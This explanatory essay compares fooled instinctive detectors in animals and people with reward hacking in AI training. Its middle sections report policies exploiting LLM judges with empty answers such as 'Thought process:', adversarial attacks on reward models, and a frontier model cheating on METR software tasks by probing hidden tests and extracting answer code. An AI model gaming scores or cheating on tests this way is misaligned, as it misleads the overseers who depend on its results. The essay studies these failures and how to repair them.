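In 1958 Harlow thought that infants gained as much security from the cloth mother as from a real one, though he had observed only two infants with real mothers and called for a proper test. Arling and Harlow's *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys* later reported that females raised without their mothers or other young monkeys to play with were markedly deficient as mothers, and that their own infants were unusually aggressive and played less. It is hard to say how much of this came from losing a mother, since the females had also lacked playmates. Lecture notes from Columbia University on monkeys isolated for 6 to 12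 months report that an artificial mother prevented the most extreme symptoms and that contact with other young monkeys relieved more of them.

The cloth mother could raise the signal and keep it high for months, and the infants were better off with it than with a wire mother. But the cloth mother never taught them anything or responded to what they did, and nothing in their behaviour towards it showed that teaching and responsiveness were missing.

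### Company from a chatbot

Adults can now get company from chatbots, including some marketed as friends or partners. Unlike the monkeys, users generally know they are talking to a program, so chatbots are a useful test of insulation.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues compared talking to an AI companion with talking to another person and other activities, such as watching YouTube videos. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. People had expected it to help less than it did, so the result is harder to attribute to their expectations. A further study found reductions over a week. The relief depended especially on whether users felt heard.

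A longer trial had less encouraging results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialised less with other people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

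People who know they are talking to a machine can apparently still get some of the feeling of company. The longer trial lasted only four weeks, which is short compared with a friendship, and it can't show that the chatbot caused the average improvement, because every participant used one. It also can't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

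Neither study shows that a cue detector is responsible. The essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that people have innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. A talking chatbot supplies a voice, but a text-only chatbot supplies none of these cues, so any comfort it gives must depend on what the words mean to the reader. If innate cues produced most of the comfort, voice should have had a large and lasting advantage over text. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, voice seemed better at first, but its advantage shrank among heavy users. Perhaps some users half-believe that something is listening, in which case the error is in their concepts. Or perhaps putting a worry into words helps no matter who is listening, in which case the relief isn't a false reading.

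### When crude detectors are good enough

A detector that can be fooled may still be worth having. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that cuckoos in a nature reserve in north-eastern China had laid eggs in 62 of 373 Oriental reed warbler nests, but an earlier survey there found none in 349 barn swallow nests. A swallow there that feeds whatever begs in its nest will almost never be wrong, and even the warblers are right about five times out of six. Checking more carefully has its own risks, because a bird that throws out odd-looking eggs will sometimes throw out its own.

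A fake cue made for one detector may also fail on another. Tian and colleagues played cuckoo calls at dozens of barn swallow nests, expecting the parents to bring more food. Male swallows instead fed their chicks less often when they heard cuckoo calls than when they heard swallow chicks or nothing. Females also fed less in response to calls from cuckoos that warblers had reared. The details are uncertain because the cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than the swallow ones, and the only recording of a swallow-reared cuckoo came from one chick and was made on a mobile phone. Other parasites' calls can work on more species. In *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, Gloag and Kacelnik played house wrens the calls of a cowbird chick, which sound nothing like a wren chick's. According to Tian and colleagues, the calls made the wrens bring more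 food, and had the same effect on great tits, which cowbirds don't parasitise.

Where deceivers are common, their victims evolve defences. Kilner and her colleague Naomi Langmore discovered that some Australian hosts reject cuckoo chicks, which came as "a complete shock" to them. It remains unclear why reed warblers don't, but they do reject odd eggs. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* discusses evidence that individual birds become more tolerant of such eggs when cuckoos are rare. Warblers also learn to attack cuckoos more by watching their neighbours do so, as Langmore describes.

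Cuckoos also evolve in response to their hosts' defences. After laying, the female often gives a loud chuckling call. York and Davies found in *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy* that this call resembles a hawk's and makes the cuckoo's egg more likely to succeed, because it turns the hosts' attention to the wrong danger.

Most of these defences leave the response to begging unchanged. A warbler that has failed to drive off the adult cuckoo or reject the egg still feeds the chick. The protection comes from separate mechanisms that keep cuckoo chicks out of the nest, which evolved because a warbler that rears a cuckoo loses its own brood.

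### When the agent makes the stimulus itself

Much of this protection disappears if the agent crafts its own stimuli. A cuckoo chick evolved to get food, so once it has all it can eat, it gains nothing by sounding more convincing. An agent that makes its own stimuli gets its reward from the signal, so it can keep searching until it reaches the detector's peak. In the disc example, a forger could stop at size 10 if the bird pecked at it, but a bird that could choose its own discs would settle on size 11.

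People can also search for stimuli that fool an innate detector much faster than cuckoos and their hosts, which change over generations. A person can try several recordings in an evening and keep the one that feels best. A company that sells companions can search even faster by keeping the versions that users return to. People have already done something similar with artificial sweeteners.

The agent also has little reason to defend itself. Warblers mob cuckoos, but the woman who plays a recording of smiling faces has chosen to play it. She may lose friends by staying at home with it, and she might stop if she noticed this. But the loss is slow, and in the meantime her value signal stays high.

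A detector that responds less to a repeated stimulus may offer some protection, because it would limit the effect of any one recording. Gull chicks, for example, pecked less at the red-patched model once they had seen it too often. Such a detector helps less if the agent can keep varying the stimulus, as a chatbot does with every reply. Repetition may not weaken the response to some cues at all, since Harlow's infants showed no sign of tiring of the same cloth mother in more than five months.

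## How surface features fool the reward signals of AI systems

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions and following instructions. In this stage the model, called the policy, writes many answers, a scoring mechanism gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This number is the policy's value signal. It is usually well insulated, because the policy can affect it only through the text it submits. But the policy chooses that text, like the bird that could choose its own discs, and it gets tens of thousands of tries in a single training run.

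### Three ways to score an answer

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the better one a higher score. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard formula. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, training minimises

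−log σ(R(*x*, *y*₁) − R(*x*, *y*₂)),

where R is the network's score and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Only answers that people compared enter this formula, so nothing in it directly teaches the network how to score an answer unlike any of those. The policy then learns to write answers with a high R, usually with a deduction for moving too far from where it started.

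For some tasks, an automatic test can replace the reward model. A program compares the policy's final answer with an answer key, or runs the policy's code to see if it behaves correctly. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that these tests also make mistakes. Programs that check mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Tests of code tend to err by accepting incorrect code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from one software-repair benchmark, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

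The third option is a judge, a second language model that reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs YES or NO. The policy receives a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Developers use judges because they can handle answers that no simple program could check.

### How training finds a flaw

Ordinary training can find flaws in the score without anyone looking for them. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers at each step. In 2% of them it writes only "Thought process:", and the judge accepts this 60% of the time. That gives about three undeserved rewards per step. Each one makes the phrase slightly more common, so the next step brings slightly more rewards. Now suppose the judge accepts a lone "{" 95% of the time, but the policy writes it in only 0.3% of answers. That gives less than one reward per step, so the policy will probably exploit the phrase first, even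 though the bracket fools the judge more reliably.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this account in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. They then did 36 training runs with seven judges. In 12 of those runs, the policy exploited a flaw in the judge, and it always started with the kind of empty answer that had the highest product. That kind was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs.

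The policy in these runs was small, and the researchers had to add the empty answers to its earlier training. Without this, it almost never wrote them (19 times in 174,760 answers) and did not exploit the signal in 300 steps. A flaw in the signal is therefore harmless until the policy happens to produce an answer that exploits it.

Exploitation also happened only when the questions were hard. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of seven other answers to the same question, then divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. An empty answer that the judge accepts on a hard question is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

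Whether a policy can learn to trigger a reward signal's errors matters more than how often the errors occur. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, chosen at random. The policy couldn't learn to trigger these errors, and it still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were clean. In another experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy could learn to write that word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

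### The true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy optimises an imperfect reward model increasingly hard. Asking people to grade every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against these proxies, and scored the results with the large model. The proxy score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

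In the simplest version, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the policy from its starting behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the true score is close to

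R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers settled on this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula is *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

To illustrate with invented values, let α = 1 and β = 0.25. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, where it equals 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Reaching this peak means picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 6 gives a *d* of about 1 and a true score of about 0.75. Picking the best of 22,000 gives a *d* of about 3 and about the same true score as picking the best of 6, so the extra searching gains nothing.

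Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to a mistake like the gull chick's. If the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better. Larger reward models were more robust, with β shrinking as model size grew.

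The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation favours. The paper also describes 2025 work that found several other possible curves, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

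*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the best achievable gain in true reward from human comparisons grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may diverge from its starting point. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws beats the average by an amount that grows very slowly with the number of draws. Once K passes log M, the data can't guide any further optimisation.

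The test of how the formula depends on M, the number of comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human graders and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The formula fitted well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log M grows only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise.

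### Answers with nothing in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a training run that collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the policy's outputs eventually became "Thought Process:".

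Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such answers on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Some were stock openings, and others were a full stop, a colon or a blank space. None answers a question, so a judge should always reject them. The table gives the percentage each judge accepted, on average and for its worst combination of answer and question set.

| Judge | Average accepted (%) | Worst case (%) |
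| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary training as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with extra training on empty answers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B judges ordinary answers well. On 500 of them, its agreement with human graders was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Like the chick's detector, it works on the inputs it normally gets and fails on ones that nobody would normally produce. Among judges from the same family, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters had few false acceptances and good agreement, while the larger ones were easier to fool.

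To fix this, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled them NO, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples to train Qwen2.5-7B. The new judge rejected nearly all of the ten test answers, although none of them appeared among the added examples, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90. But the table shows that ordinary training had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions cut it further to 0.1% and, more usefully, lowered the worst case.

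These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones do better. Lyu and colleagues tested a 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on one example of each of their 14 kinds of empty answer. It accepted essentially only one, though one may be enough for a policy to exploit.

### Cheating by a frontier model

More capable models can fool a reward signal with more than a colon. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

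METR found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent set-up, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

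The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It doubts that the model is far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other test results that OpenAI shared.

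These scores were measurements, and METR did not trace the cheating to a fault in any particular training reward. But tests of this kind also serve as rewards. A policy trained on a test that counted cheating as success would learn to cheat, and these tasks evidently offered many opportunities. The cheating also differs from a painted bill, because a stolen answer can be correct even though the model skipped the work that the test was supposed to measure.

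### Are these signals really keyed to cues?

A reward model or a judge is usually a large language model that represents many concepts, probably including something like "correct solution", so grouping it with a gull chick's simple detector may seem odd.

From the policy's side, the scorer resembles the cue-keyed signal f(*o*), because it stays fixed while the policy learns and receives only text. The scorer's concepts are separate from the policy's, so the policy can't alter them by changing its own thinking, as the woman could when she rehearsed reasons why people must love her. It can only look for text that triggers them.

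One way to test whether the scorer itself relies on surface cues is to reword an answer while keeping its meaning. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a reward model that scores each step of an argument. When the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the reward model had scored only the validity of the reasoning, rephrasing would not have lowered the reward. But more than half of the gain remained, so the reward model was responding to more than the exact words.

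The false acceptances that Zhao and colleagues recorded are also too irregular to come from a simple detector. Claude 4 accepted a blank answer to 57.7% of the questions in one set of mathematics problems, but to none in a set covering general subjects. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the reference answer and the policy's answer, without the question, its false acceptances on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero. If a colon worked like the red patch on a bill, it should have fooled the judge with or without the question. The judge may sometimes work out the answer itself and then credit the policy with it, but this is a guess.

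These reward signals therefore fall between sensory cues and concepts. They take surface features as input, and their processing of those features is partly conceptual but unreliable far from the training examples. A persuasive argument can also mislead some judges, which is a different failure from accepting a blank space as an answer.

### How far repairs go

Unlike the reed warbler, designers can find the fakes first and retrain the detector on them. Bukharin and colleagues automated the search by training a policy to attack a reward model. This policy earned reward for answers that the target model scored highly but another reward model scored very poorly. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against several leading reward models, which gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training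 data as examples to reject, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Ordinary policies could then train against the repaired model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit it.

Such repairs may help even when they lower the usual measure of quality. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that a reward model with strong training of this type did worse than the original on held-out comparisons, but policies trained against it were better. Lyu and colleagues found that, of two related judges, policies more often exploited the one with higher accuracy on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Choosing a reward signal by its accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore favour one that is easier to exploit.

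A narrow fix is sometimes enough. The *Gaia2* paper (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge. Adding a check on output style stopped the exploit. In other cases, fixing one flaw leads the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch in four runs by automatically rejecting one kind of empty answer. The policies then exploited a different kind, which the researchers had correctly predicted in three of the four runs.

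Retraining a judge on the fakes that a policy has found reduces false acceptances, but the judge can still be fooled. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, retraining cut the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused. But when the researchers searched again from scratch, they found new strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' repair has been tested only offline, on fixed lists of answers, so it is unclear how well it would work against a policy that keeps searching for new fakes during training.

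Retraining the reward model repeatedly brings smaller and smaller gains, if Gao and colleagues' formula is right. They calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, and retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback each time, adds β*d* log *k* to the true score. The second round adds 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*. They derived this from simplifying assumptions rather than from an experiment, and warned that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

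Designers could also periodically consult a signal that nothing can fool, such as the judgment of careful human experts, and use a cheaper one in between. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a perfectly reliable checker took turns with a flawed one. Using the reliable checker every ten steps turned a permanent stall in learning into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and a designer who could do that would have little need for the flawed checker. Even then, the policy kept producing the text that triggered the flaw.

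## How motivated reasoning changes what a concept-keyed signal reads

The woman with the concept-keyed signal could raise it by sitting alone and rehearsing reasons why people must love her, but few people try to persuade themselves so openly. Usually the wish to be loved influences the ordinary steps of forming a belief. It can affect where she looks for evidence, when she stops looking, how she weighs what she finds, what she remembers, and what she counts as love.

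### Where a wish gets in

A wish can keep people from looking at the evidence, as with the taxpayer who won't open the budgeting program. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, cite a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Before testing, they were optimistic about their chances but reluctant to take the test that would have settled the question. Engelmann and colleagues point out that observations like this can't show that the wish caused the optimism.

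A person can also search honestly but stop at a convenient moment. Suppose the woman's letters are equally likely to be warm or cool, and she goes by the majority. She opens one letter and stops if it is warm. If it is cool, she decides one letter is too few to judge by and opens two more. She will finish with a warm majority 62.5% of the time, even though she never misreads a letter. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls this "freezing". Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, agrees that it happens but thinks wishes also affect which beliefs and rules people use along the way.

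In one of Kunda's experiments, what people wanted to be true affected how they weighed evidence. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. There was no such difference among men. The men presumably had similar prior beliefs about caffeine to the women's, so the women who consumed a lot probably doubted the article because they had something to fear.

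Memory is selective in a similar way. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked both groups to recall their own past behaviour. Those who had been led to value introversion recalled more episodes of introverted behaviour, and recalled them faster.

Finally, a person can accept all the evidence and change what the category includes. Most people think they are above average in many ways, and researchers found that this tendency is stronger for traits people can define to suit themselves, such as sensitivity. It weakened when the researchers supplied a specific definition. Similarly, a woman who finds that her husband has been writing to a former lover may accept every fact about the letters but decide that writing does not count as betrayal. If she would not excuse the same letters from her sister's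 husband, she has probably changed the definition for comfort rather than because she has learned something.

### A model of how far a belief bends

Let *p* be the probability of being loved that the woman's evidence supports, and let *q* be the probability she ends up believing. Her value signal rises by *v* for each unit of *q*. Departing from the evidence has a cost, which grows with the square of the distance and with a number *c* that represents how hard the evidence is to explain away. Suppose she settles on the *q* that maximises

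*vq* − (*c*/2)(*q* − *p*)².

As *q* rises, the benefit grows at the rate *v* and the cost at the rate *c*(*q* − *p*). The best *q* is *p* + *v*/*c*, where the two rates are equal, or 1 if that sum is more than 1. If *p* is 0.3 and *v* is 1, she ends up 80% sure that she is loved when the evidence is easy to explain away and *c* is 2, but only 40% sure when *c* is 10. In the earlier example, rehearsing reasons beat seeing a friend only if it lifted her belief above 0.6, so she would stay at home in the first case and go out in the second.

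The model never predicts complete honesty when *v* is positive. Even when *c* is 10, moving from 0.30 to 0.31 brings a benefit of 0.01 and a penalty of only 0.0005.

Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations*, reach a similar result without charging people for distorting their beliefs. In their theory, people enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now. But they also act on their optimism, and their actions turn out worse. In the simplest version, a person looks forward to some consumption in one period and enjoys it in the next. Brunnermeier and Parker write her well-being as

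½βÊ[*u*] + ½βE[*u*],

where *u* is the utility of the consumption, β is a discount factor, Ê is the expectation under her own beliefs, and E is the expectation under the true probabilities. Her beliefs maximise the whole sum, but she chooses her actions to maximise Ê[*u*], because she takes her beliefs to be correct. A slight bias costs little because an action close to the best one is nearly as good. If she slightly overrates a friend's affection, for example, she may lend him a little too much money.

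Brunnermeier and Parker treat this calculation as hard-wired rather than conscious, and the person doesn't know that her beliefs are biased. They also assume that nobody can believe in an impossible event, so someone can overrate her chances of winning a lottery only if she has a ticket.

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole give memory a larger role. Brunnermeier and Parker describe their work as treating a person as a series of selves who remember imperfectly and in effect play a game against one another. An earlier self can influence what a later one believes, partly because the later self treats past actions as evidence. This helps with a difficulty in the simple model, where the woman seems to need to know *p* while believing *q*. She knows what is in a cool letter when she puts it in the drawer tonight, but a year from now she may remember only the warm ones.

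### Waiting for an electric shock

Both the simple model and *Optimal Expectations* predict that people will deceive themselves less when their mistakes have worse consequences. Engelmann and colleagues tested this prediction and the more basic one that a threat distorts belief. Their first experiment is close to a direct test of the concept "safe".

Sixty people at the University of Amsterdam saw a striped patch on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, they had a one in three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers didn't affect the shock, and correct ones could win money, so they had a material incentive to report what they saw. The experimenters varied which direction was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" can't explain the results.

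People were right about 72.3% of the safe patches and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The gap was about 8 points for the patches hardest to judge, and statistically significant only for those. A repeat with 50 people found the main effect again. Three online experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

| Threat and task | People | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
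| Shock, one tilted patch | 60 | 4.1 |
| Loss, one tilted patch | 221 | 16.5 |
| Loss, eight tilted patches in a row | 426 | 4.3 |
| Loss, judging whether most dots are red or blue | 407 | 8.5 |

Contrary to the prediction, higher stakes made little difference. In the first three experiments, the researchers multiplied the prize for accuracy by 20 to 200. People worked harder for the larger prize, judging by response times and their own reports, but their wishful thinking did not decrease. Raising the threatened loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance.

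The formula *q* = *p* + *v*/*c* is therefore partly wrong, because it makes the distortion grow in proportion to *v*. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception may instead carry no penalty up to a certain point and be impossible beyond it. Then *q* would be *p* + *k*, where *k* depends on how ambiguous the evidence is and hardly at all on how much the person wants the conclusion. This is much like the penalty-free range of beliefs in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*.

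The dot task shows what can reduce *k*. People had up to 40 seconds to look at 100 dots, so they could count them. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little sign of wishful thinking, while those who said they never counted were right 73% of the time. Among people who sometimes counted, the larger prize did reduce wishful thinking. The money seems to have helped only when it led people to collect better evidence. If the same holds outside the laboratory, reminding the woman how much she has to lose by misjudging her husband may do little good, and showing her his bank statements may do more.

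The experiments don't show whether the distorted beliefs made anyone feel safer. People who showed more wishful thinking tended to report more anxiety, perhaps because anxious people have more reason to deceive themselves, but the link was weak. The effects were also modest. Across the four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones, so the threat moved accuracy about 4 points either side of the midpoint, far less than the move from 0.3 to 0.8 in the example.

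Fear may also distort beliefs more than hope does. In a fifth experiment with 600 people, some lost 50p when a certain pattern appeared and others gained 50p, with the same range of final earnings in both groups. The people facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The people hoping for gains were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain, which looks like pessimism. Some of them may have been hedging, since the accuracy prize would console them if they correctly answered "no gain". On this evidence, the woman's fear of being unloved would distort her beliefs more than a hope of being loved even more would.

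### Good news and bad news

A small bias matters more if it affects every new piece of evidence. Suppose the woman's belief moves a fifth of the way towards certainty after each sign of affection, but only a tenth of the way towards zero after each sign of coldness. If three signs in ten are affectionate, her belief will hover around 0.46, whereas equal fractions would keep it around 0.3. She can't correct this by collecting more signs, because she will treat those unequally too.

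Psychologists have looked for this pattern by asking people to estimate their chance of a misfortune such as card fraud, telling them how common it really is, and asking again. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, found that healthy people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, while depressed people changed theirs about equally. The groups differed clearly (regression coefficient 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.18), but the results for pleasant events were inconclusive.

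The method has critics, including Punit Shah, one of Hobbs's co-authors. As Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* explains, Shah and others argued that perfectly rational people would look optimistic in these tests because misfortunes tend to be uncommon. One possible reason is that an uncommon misfortune often falls mainly on a high-risk minority, which leaves most people at below-average risk.

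Suppose a woman's careful habits halve her odds of card fraud. If she thinks the average risk is 20%, she should estimate her own at 11.1%. If she then learns that the average is 30%, she should raise her estimate to 17.6%, a change of 6.5 points. If she had instead thought the average was 40%, she should have started at 25% and lowered her estimate to 17.6%, a change of 7.4 points. She is wrong about the average by 10 points in both cases, but even with perfect reasoning she changes her estimate more after good news.

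Defenders of the effect have tried to rule this out. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* simulated how an unbiased reasoner would have revised each estimate. The simulated reasoner changed its estimates more after bad news, while the participants changed theirs more after good news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* reports that the effect survived three tests critics had proposed and also appeared for pleasant events.

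In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) then reported the same imbalance for neutral events, which nobody has a reason to be optimistic about. If that is right, wishes can't be causing the imbalance. But Garrett and Sharot (2023) tried to replicate the result and found no imbalance. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, they also identify what they consider statistical errors in the original analysis. The entry for *Optimism where there is none* in FORRT's replication database lists only this attempt, which came from researchers defending the optimism effect.

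The shock and loss experiments are better evidence than the card-fraud task that wishes change beliefs, because the experimenters decided which answer people would want to be true. People come to the card-fraud task with their own circumstances and prior knowledge, and much of the argument is about how to allow for these.

### The need for a reasonable excuse

Kunda argues that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", because they must be able to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memories for beliefs that support the conclusion they want. This feels like honest reasoning to them, and they don't notice that they would have found different beliefs if they had wanted a different conclusion.

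Much of the evidence for this limit comes from people who shifted their views but did not abandon them. In one study, extraverts saw themselves as less extraverted after reading that introversion was useful, yet they still rated themselves well above the introverts. In another, people watched a man get a perfect score at history trivia. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower and put more of his score down to luck than those who expected to be his partner. But they still thought he was better than average.

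Two studies of dating are closer to the woman's problem. In the first, people watched three strangers talking and liked best the one they expected to go out with. In the second, white men expecting a date with a white woman did not rate her more highly than men expecting only a brief meeting did. The men knew little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours, and Kunda's explanation is that this was too little to build a favourable impression from.

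This limit gives a concept-keyed signal some protection. When the woman's sister hasn't phoned for a month, the woman can tell herself that her sister may be busy. After three years, that excuse also has to explain the missed birthdays and the calls to everyone else in the family, so it is harder to believe. The woman's belief can stay too high, but only within limits. The protection is weak while the evidence is ambiguous, though, and a cold husband's behavior can stay ambiguous for a long time.

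### Whether skill loosens the limit

If people need a justification to believe what they want, those who are good at constructing justifications should be able to believe more of what they want. Kunda raised the related possibility that people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion may think harder, and may therefore find more justifications. In 1990 she knew of no serious attempt to test this.

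Some findings fit her suggestion. In a study of whether to raise the drinking age to 21, people who cared about the issue thought more about the arguments on both sides, but their thoughts were also more partisan. But they held more extreme opinions to begin with, which might explain the difference. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the law professor Dan Kahan points to research in which people's goals unconsciously steered careful analysis as well as gut reactions. In some of these studies, even expert scientists judged evidence partly by whether they liked its conclusion.

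Other findings suggest that careful thought limits the effect of wishes on judgement. When researchers gave students strong arguments for an unwelcome policy, such as higher tuition fees, the students it would affect were more persuaded than the others. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who expected to have to justify their judgements to others showed less of several common biases, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

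Engelmann and colleagues paid people for accuracy while threatening them with something unpleasant. When people tried harder at a task on which effort couldn't improve their accuracy, their wishful thinking didn't change. That counts somewhat against Kunda's suggestion, although a patch that appears for 150 milliseconds gives a person little to argue about.

These results may be compatible. Effort spent collecting evidence leaves less room for a comforting belief, since someone counting dots can hardly avoid the right answer. But effort spent interpreting evidence can make more room, because someone trying to explain a cold letter can keep producing explanations, and a cleverer person will produce better ones. This is only a plausible reading, as none of these studies directly compared skilled and unskilled arguers on the same question.

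### Turning off sympathy

People can also stop an unpleasant signal by changing a category. In *Social drives 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that humans have an innate drive that makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. He calls this effect "Sympathy Reward". People who see someone suffering can relieve their own discomfort by helping or by keeping themselves from feeling sympathy.

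Byrnes lists several ways to avoid or weaken sympathy for someone who is suffering. The simplest is to look away and think about something else. An observer can also look at the sufferer without feeling that he is a person, by concentrating on his deformities or treating him as an automaton. An observer who regards the sufferer as an enemy may even feel good about the suffering. He can also decide that the sufferer is unimportant, which weakens the sympathy, or persuade himself that the sufferer is doing fine.

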